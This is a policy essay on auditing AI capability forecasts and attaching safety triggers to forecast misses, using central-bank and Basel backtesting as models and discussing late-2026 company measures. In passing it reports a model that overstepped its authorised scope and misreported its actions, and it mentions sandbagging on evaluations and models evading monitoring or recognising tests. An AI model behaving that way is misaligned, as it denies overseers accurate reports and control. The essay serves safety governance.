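Even a few forecast errors can be a useful warning. In *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* (2026), the Oxford economists Castle, Doornik and Hendry argue that a series of large errors that grow in the same direction most likely comes from a sudden change in the trend. A faulty measurement normally causes one large error. If the quantity jumps once and then resumes its old growth, the errors stay about the same size. They keep growing only if the quantity has started to rise or fall at a different rate.

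The size of the errors matters, because even a perfect forecaster will have two successive errors in the same direction half the time. In the procedure Castle and colleagues propose, the forecaster corrects for the first large error but keeps the old trend. If the next error is also large and in the same direction, the forecaster tests whether a new trend explains both errors better than a single jump would, and switches to the new trend if it does.

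Castle and colleagues simulated this 10,000 times, with 80 observations before each change. When the change in growth per period was at least four times the usual random variation, the first error was statistically significant more than 90 per cent of the time. A change half that size was about as easy to detect by the second error. Correcting for a new trend when the old one still held made the forecasts slightly worse. The loss of accuracy was greatest after just one observation, which is one reason to wait for a second error.

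They then applied the procedure to monthly British prices and found four changes of trend between 2021 and 2023. Using data up to April 2022, their forecasts of the price level for the next 16 months had a root mean squared error of less than 0.5 per cent, and captured the peak of inflation and much of the fall that followed. However, they made these forecasts when they already knew that inflation had surged. The forecasts also failed at each new change of trend until one or two more months of data were available.

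The same economists conclude in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (2026) that the Bank's slow reactions, as well as unpredictable shocks, contributed to its errors. According to INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods*, they want the Bank to use their approach alongside its existing models. Abiry and colleagues think the approach could be a valuable extension to the Bank's methods.

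The approach might have helped forecasters at OpenAI in 2026. On METR's two trend lines, pretraining loss would have been about 0.03 below the old trend three months after the February turning point, 0.07 below it after six months and 0.10 below it after nine. A forecaster who kept using the old trend would have made growing errors in the same direction. In the invented record, seven of the eight errors are positive, but they do not grow steadily, so a constant bias is a more likely explanation than a change in trend.

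Castle and colleagues had more than ten years of monthly data, whereas a developer that trains two large models a year gets only two forecast errors a year. The developer could also train a small model every month with its latest methods and compare the loss with a forecast made beforehand. Two or three large errors in the same direction would suggest that the relationship between computation and loss had changed, perhaps in time to revise the forecast for the next large run. These monthly tests would not detect a change that appears only in large models or after post-training.

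### Safeguards and cancelled runs

A forecast can lead a developer to prevent a harm. Hendry and Muellbauer argue that a successful forecast of a problem is not a failure if the problem then does not occur. The auditor has to be clear about what the forecasters predicted. Suppose they give a model a 60 per cent chance of crossing a cyberattack threshold, and the developer responds by improving its security. If the model crosses the threshold and nobody steals it, the lack of a theft does not count against the forecast. Evaluators can still test the model and score the forecast normally, because better security around the weights does not change what the model can do.

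The developer might instead change the training, for example by removing material about hacking from the data. The original forecast assumed the data would include this material, so reviewers should first estimate the effect of removing it, as they would for any other changed assumption. A low score after such a change does not show that the original forecast was too high.

If the developer cancels the training run, there is no result to compare with the forecast, so it stays unscored. It should not count as a success because nothing bad happened, or as a failure because the dangerous model never appeared.

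Cancelled runs can also make good forecasters look biased. Suppose two planned models would both score 50 per cent, and the forecasters predict 60 for one and 40 for the other. Their average error is zero. The developer cancels the run with the higher forecast, so the auditor sees only the model that scored 10 points above its forecast. If this happens repeatedly, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the forecasters underestimate scores.

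The auditor should report how many forecasts are unscored and how high they were. To get some evidence about a cancelled run, the developer could train a much smaller model with the same data and methods, if that is safe, and compare its capabilities with a forecast made in advance for a model of that size. This comparison could not be used to score the original forecast, but it might show whether the forecasters had misjudged the new methods.

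### Who should audit, when, and what to publish

The forecasters should explain each error in writing, since they know their method best. Somebody else should run the tests and judge how much each cause contributed to the error, because the forecasters have an interest in blaming events rather than their own method. A developer could give this job to an internal reviewer who reports to the board and had no part in the forecast or the training run. An outside evaluator with a sealed copy of the forecast could then repeat the calculations. Both should choose their tests before they see the results.

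The reviewer should examine each error within about a month of the final evaluation, and before the forecasters finalize their forecasts for the next large run. Once a year, the reviewer should repeat the statistical tests on the whole record. If the forecasters also predicted the highest score anyone could get from the model within a year, evaluators would have to retest the model at the end of that year.

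Central banks and fiscal councils already follow similar schedules. For more than a decade, the Bank of England published a review of its recent forecast errors in most years, and fuller evaluations less often. Its staff are now looking for ways to bring its evaluation results into each quarterly forecast, and have built a pilot dashboard that lets the interest rate committee explore those results. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has published a full evaluation every year since 2011.

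A published audit should list every forecast with its result, including the unscored ones. It should also give the number of forecasts behind each test, the estimated causes of large errors and, where possible, the data and code. If a developer thinks exact scores would help competitors or attackers, it could give the scores to a regulator and publish each error in standard deviations of the forecast. In the invented record for cyberattack capability, the model scored 73 per cent, against an overall median of 56 and a standard deviation of about 11.5. The public audit would report an error of +1.5 standard deviations, which shows how surprising the result was without revealing the score.

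The audit should also state what the forecasters will change, so that the next auditor can check whether they made the changes and whether their errors shrank. After its 2024 evaluation, for example, the Office for Budget Responsibility planned to improve how its inflation forecast captures the indirect effects of energy prices and to develop several new equations for wages.

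## Changing safety commitments after a forecast miss

When a central bank finds large errors in its forecasts, it usually changes its models and procedures. After the inflation surge, the Bank of England improved how its main model handles energy prices and gave its committee more scenarios. It had no rule tying the interest rate to the size of the error, and the committee kept setting the rate by a vote at each meeting.

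This makes sense for a central bank. Inflation can exceed a forecast because of a brief energy shock or a lasting rise in wage growth, and the right interest rate is different in each case. An automatic rate change could also do harm in either direction. For example, a needless increase may cause a recession. The committee meets eight times a year, so it can correct a bad decision fairly quickly.

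An AI developer has more reason to decide in advance what a forecast miss will change. It can't recover a stolen copy of a model's weights, and it can respond to a miss by strengthening security, which takes time and money but does not make a model more dangerous. Its leaders will also be most tempted to explain a miss away when the next training run is ready to start.

### Rules that already attach consequences

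Missing Britain's inflation target has a fixed consequence. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2 per cent target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the chancellor. The letter must explain why inflation moved so far from the target, what the Bank is doing about it, and when the Bank expects inflation to return to target. If inflation is still more than one point off target three months later, the governor must write again. The Bank of England's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (September 2026) is a recent example.

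The governor has to write the letter when inflation misses the target, whether or not the Bank's forecast was correct. In November the Bank forecast inflation of 4.0 per cent at the end of 2027. If that forecast is exactly right, the governor will have to write one, but if inflation falls to 2 per cent, no letter will be required even though the forecast will have missed by two percentage points.

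Banking regulation has a rule that penalises bad forecasts directly. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, allows a bank to use its own model to estimate how much it could lose by trading. The estimate helps determine how much capital the bank needs, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. To test the model, the bank uses it to estimate a loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, it should have two or three larger losses, called exceptions. The bank multiplies its modelled capital requirement by a number that depends on how many it had:

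| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

If a bank's model gives a figure of £100 million, the bank needs £150 million of capital when it is in the green zone and £200 million when it is in the red. These multipliers come from the committee's current standard. Countries that have not yet adopted it use older multipliers, from 3 to 4. The current standard also requires each trading desk to be tested separately. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must stop using the bank's model and apply a standard formula.

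The penalties rise gradually because the count is an imperfect test. An accurate model produces five or more exceptions about 11 per cent of the time, but ten or more only about 0.03 per cent of the time. If a model understates the risk so that large losses happen on two days in 100, the bank is still in the green zone about 44 per cent of the time. A bank in the amber zone can therefore try to persuade its supervisor that its model is sound, but a bank in the red zone can expect the full penalty.

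### A graded trigger for developers

A trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, for what must change when a stated condition is met. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written for the organisation SaferAI, proposes building safety policies from pairs of thresholds. One sets a level of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and the other sets a level of protection, such as how often containment works. If a model reaches the danger threshold, its developer must meet the matching protection threshold or pause development.

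The pairs depend on how much risk the developer, or preferably a regulator, will accept. Campos and colleagues, for example, suggest a limit of a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts could then judge which tasks a model would have to solve to raise that chance by a given amount. The developer would do this work before training and use scaling laws to predict which protections it will need, so that it does not have to stop and work them out after the model is finished.

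A prediction that is too low would leave such a developer with protections designed for a weaker model. The trigger proposed here would also make the developer more cautious about its next prediction, but nobody has tested this trigger. For the trigger to work, the developer would have to forecast ten dangerous capabilities before each large run and give each one an upper bound that the result should have a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. This bound is the top of an 80 per cent range if the result is equally likely to fall above or below that range.

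| Result | Required response |
|---|---|
| One or two capabilities above their upper bounds | Publish an explanation within a month |
| Three or more in one run | Also widen the ranges and safety margins for the next run, and test the next model twice as often during training |
| Three or more in two of the last three runs | Also complete the security upgrades for the next capability threshold before starting another large run |
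| A model crosses a capability threshold that the forecast gave less than a 1 per cent chance | Start no large run until the protections for that threshold are in place and an outside reviewer has accepted a revised forecasting method |

As in the governor's letter, the forecasters would explain why they missed, what they will change and when they expect the change to take effect. If errors in the ten capabilities were independent, even good forecasters would have to write such an explanation after about 65 per cent of runs, so writing one should not count as an admission of failure.

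Wider forecast ranges can make a safety commitment stricter even if its wording stays the same. In the invented record for cyberattack capability, widening only the upper half of the range raised the estimated chance of reaching the higher threshold from 7 to 16 per cent. If the developer has promised to delay any run with a chance of 10 per cent or more, it would have to delay this run because of the wider range alone.

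The pause applies only when a model crosses a threshold that the forecast gave less than a 1 per cent chance. The limit is this low because the developer is forecasting several thresholds at once. If ten independent thresholds each had a chance just under 5 per cent, and the forecast was correct, the model would cross at least one in about 40 per cent of runs. With chances just under 1 per cent, the figure is about 10 per cent. Crossing a threshold that the forecast gave a 30 per cent chance would not lead to this pause, but the developer should have prepared for it, and its ordinary safety framework would still apply.

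Reviewers should judge a miss against the overall forecast made before training, which accounts for possible changes to the training plan. Otherwise the developer could double the computation, produce a much stronger model and argue that the forecast never covered a run of that size. In the invented record, the model scored 73 per cent, above the overall range's upper limit of 71. The developer would have to publish an explanation, even though the extra computation accounts for much of the error. It would not have to pause, because the January forecast gave the model an 11 per cent chance of reaching the higher threshold.

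### How often the trigger would be wrong

If all ten bounds are right and the errors are independent, the chance that exactly k results exceed their bounds is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k capabilities from ten. The chances of zero, one and two are about 35, 39 and 19 per cent. That leaves a 7 per cent chance of three or more, which would be a false alarm. Now suppose the forecasts are so low that each result really has a 40 per cent chance of exceeding its bound. Three or more will then do so about 83 per cent of the time. This looks like a good test for a single training run.

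Correlated errors make the test much weaker. The next table assumes bell-shaped errors. Its middle two rows also assume a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors.

| Errors | Exceedances needed | False alarms when the bounds are right | Bad forecasts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 7% | 83% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 3 | 14% | 61% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 5 | 6% | 41% |
| Perfect correlation | Any number | 10% | 40% |

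With a correlation of 0.5, false alarms double and the trigger misses nearly two in five cases of bad forecasting. Requiring five exceedances brings false alarms back down, but the trigger then misses most cases of bad forecasting. With perfect correlation, the ten capabilities provide no more information than one.

Looking at several runs helps. Suppose a rule is triggered when at least two of the last three runs each have three or more exceedances. If the errors in different runs are independent, this rule has a false alarm rate of about 6 per cent and detects about 66 per cent of bad forecasts. But a developer that trains two large models a year would have to wait at least six months after the first bad result, and often longer. The proposal therefore requires wider ranges after one bad run and leaves the more expensive security work until there is stronger evidence.

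The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of runs. At 14 per cent per run, a developer with good forecasts has about a 78 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in ten runs. It should therefore respond to a single bad run with measures it could accept having taken unnecessarily, such as extra tests and wider margins, which are less disruptive than a long pause.

Widening the range may also be the wrong fix. If results really exceed their upper bounds 40 per cent of the time and the medians are right, the true standard deviation must be five times the one the forecasters used. Medians that are too low by about one standard deviation, or 11 points in the invented record, would also explain the misses. That is a smaller error, so the forecasts are more likely to be too low than too narrow. The developer can use wider ranges as a temporary precaution, but its auditor should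 still check for bias before the next run.

### Forecasts that are too high

An unexpectedly strong result is a better reason to tighten safety commitments than an unexpectedly weak one is to loosen them. A low score may only reflect poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance, but it is much harder for a model to solve difficult hacking tasks without being able to hack. The main exceptions are cheating and tasks that leaked into the training data, and evaluators can check for both. Underestimating a model is also usually a worse mistake than overestimating it.

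Commitments that could only become stricter would eventually be out of proportion to the danger, and would give the company's leaders more reason to dispute every miss. Basel's rule avoids this because old exceptions drop out of the count after 250 trading days. A developer could return to its normal ranges and margins after three consecutive runs without a trigger, if an outside reviewer agrees that the elicitation was good. It should not remove protections from a model that already exists, or from one whose capabilities have crossed a threshold, solely because of a weak result.

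Forecasters could also avoid the trigger by setting their bounds too high. Banks seem to have done something similar. *Do Banks Overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined six large Canadian banks over a combined 7,354 trading days. If the banks' estimates had been accurate, losses would have exceeded them on about 74 of those days, but they did so on only two. The banks overstated their possible losses even though this increased the capital they needed.

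For an AI developer, exaggerated forecasts would at least lead to stronger protections. But if every forecast has an upper bound of 95 per cent, a security team cannot tell which run needs the most preparation, and people may start to ignore the warnings. Auditors can discourage this with an interval score, which penalises both wide ranges and results outside them. For an 80 per cent range, the penalty is

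penalty = width of range + 10 × distance of result outside range

In the invented record, the forecast range was 41 to 71 and the result was 73, so the penalty is 50, with 30 for the width of the range and 20 for the miss. A padded range of 41 to 95 would have contained the result but received a penalty of 54. If the model had scored 60, the original range would have received a penalty of 30 and the padded range 54. Forecasters get the lowest average penalty by giving an honest range.

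The trigger would also discourage developers from deliberately forecasting too low. A developer could avoid a delay by cutting 5 points from all its forecasts. If forecast errors had a standard deviation of 11 points, this would raise each result's chance of exceeding its upper bound from 10 to about 20 per cent. The chance of three or more exceedances would rise from 7 per cent to about a third if the errors were independent. The developer would avoid a delay before one run but would be much more likely to face extra requirements before the next.

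### Who may waive the trigger

Any fixed rule will sometimes produce a bad result. When the pandemic hit financial markets in 2020, many banks had losses that their models had not predicted. Counting all of these losses against the banks could have meant requiring much more capital in the middle of a crisis, which might have made banks lend less. The European Union changed its law so that supervisors, but not the banks themselves, could decide to ignore such losses in 2020 and 2021 if they did not come from faults in a bank's model.

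In most countries, a developer has no equivalent supervisor. In one untested arrangement, the directors who oversee the forecasters would decide whether to waive wider margins or extra tests. Waiving a security upgrade or pause would also require an outside evaluator's agreement. The company would publish each waiver with its reasons, and the waiver would expire after one training run. If the evaluator refused, the chief executive could appeal to a regulator, if there was one.

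Governments could take over the most serious decisions. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk. He wants it to follow a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project supports this power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risk is still weak. A trigger based on counting results would require fewer of these judgements. People could still argue about whether a test was valid, so the forecast record should state who will settle such disputes.

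### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic took or proposed several unusual safety measures in late 2026. Public accounts do not attribute any of them to a forecast miss:

| Measure | Stated reason | Role of a forecast miss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | None reported |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment | None reported |
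| OpenAI proposed common limits on pretraining loss | The need for shared safety standards | None reported, but loss had departed from its earlier trend |

OpenAI confirmed in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). OpenAI expected it to carry out more complex tasks with less human help.

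*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the scope of its authorised work, and the other whether it reported its actions properly. OpenAI therefore scrapped the launch because of tests on a model it had already trained. The planned launch suggests that OpenAI had expected the model to pass, but the company published no forecast that anyone could check against the results. Even a perfect forecast of the model's hacking skill would not have predicted these results, so developers may need to forecast measures of alignment as well as capability.

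Anthropic's delay came earlier, before pretraining. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Amodei did not mention a missed forecast.

Outsiders had no way to check how much the delay changed Anthropic's plans. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post about it, one reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the next few weeks on post-training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a deception. A forecast record filed with an outside evaluator before the announcement could settle the question by showing when Anthropic had planned to start the run.

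### Whether a pause can survive competition

Anthropic dropped its original commitment to pause, arguing that less careful rivals would otherwise set the pace of AI development. For the same reason, a company might abandon a trigger the first time it applied if following it meant losing its place at the frontier.

The first steps of the proposed trigger avoid most of this problem. One company can publish explanations, widen its forecast ranges and test more often without falling far behind. A pause is harder, though Anthropic's experience suggests a short one need not alarm investors. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. A single day's price is weak evidence, and investors may react differently to a pause caused by an embarrassing forecast miss.

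A short pretraining delay may also do little to slow capabilities. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because research continues during the delay, but thinks this is a slight underestimate. The main benefit of such a delay is therefore that it gives a security team time to finish its work before the new weights exist. The developer should also make a new forecast before it restarts, because researchers may have found better training methods during the delay.

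A waiting period could slow progress more. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that applying the 60 to 90 day wait to every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic kept using it as AI research became automated. All these estimates are very uncertain. A developer could add a longer waiting period to its trigger after repeated misses, since a company that keeps underestimating its models has good reason not to use the newest one to speed up its research immediately.

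Competitors would have less reason to resist a pause if the same rule applied to all of them. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei's proposal to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The AI Futures Project would prefer to cap the computation that companies use for AI research. Such a cap would not depend on capability forecasts or correct judgments about whether a model was safe. But it might be harder to introduce than a rule about individual models, because it would affect every research project a company has.

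### Common limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's proposed limits would apply the same kind of rule to pretraining loss, requiring a safety milestone before any company went further. Pachocki's example is a replacement for current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

In the proposal, Pachocki forecasts that models will gain "further transformative capabilities" when loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He does not know what those capabilities will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects models to become harder to monitor and better at recognising tests.

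OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the rate Cotra and Denain estimated for the period since February, loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the older rate, reaching those levels would take about 17 and 28 months. A company that trusted the older trend could believe it had more than a year to meet the safety milestone when it had less than three months.

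OpenAI has not published what loss it expected for its 2026 models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the acceleration was a forecast miss. If it had planned several larger training runs, as the commenter gw suggests, its forecasters may have predicted much of the change.

According to Lorica, Anthropic objects that companies at the limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the time to find better training methods. OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, so a company could probably obey the limit and still build a much more dangerous model.

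In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then help build still more capable models despite the limit on pre-training perplexity.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about research that companies complete but do not use, which they call an overhang. Suppose a developer stops at the limit for a year but keeps improving its algorithms. If it then drops the commitment, it could quickly train a model close to the one it would have built without any limit. Someone might also steal the improvements and use them elsewhere. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict progress in pretraining algorithms.

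A company could also manipulate the measurement. A model that never produced the letter Z would be almost as useful, but it would assign zero probability to any word containing that letter, so its measured loss would be infinite. Auditors would notice a trick this crude, but a company might find a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues suggest letting technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train a copy of the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would still be unclear, such as when a company raises its loss by changing its training method for an ordinary reason.

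Companies' losses are also hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, but one company divides them into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,900. If both models have a total loss of 988, the first model's loss is 0.76 per token and the second's is only 0.52. A limit stated per token would stop the second company much sooner. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a limit that didn't adjust for this. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was not hard. A limit on the total loss for a shared piece of text would largely remove the problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a suitable dataset.

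Others were more positive. Mowshowitz argues that companies should publish their losses even if outsiders cannot yet compare them, because the trend within one company's models is the most useful information at first. He also quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to computation as a measure for slowing AI development, since much recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, which Pachocki's post did not provide for. They think a delay is useful unless the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

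The more serious problem is how to decide when companies may go past a limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, doubted that researchers would soon have strong evidence that it was safe to continue. A vague milestone would let each company decide for itself that it had done enough, while a very demanding one might never be met. Before any company reaches a limit, the people who set it should therefore specify what evidence is needed to lift it and who will judge that evidence.

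A company could combine such a limit with a trigger for forecast misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is a loss of 0.70 and the forecast for a planned run is 0.715, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The run then has about a 7 per cent chance of crossing the limit. If the company's previous run ended far below its forecast loss, the trigger might require the company to double the standard deviation to 0.02, which would raise the chance to about 23 per cent. A company that had promised to keep the chance below 10 per cent would then have to plan a smaller run or meet the safety milestone first.
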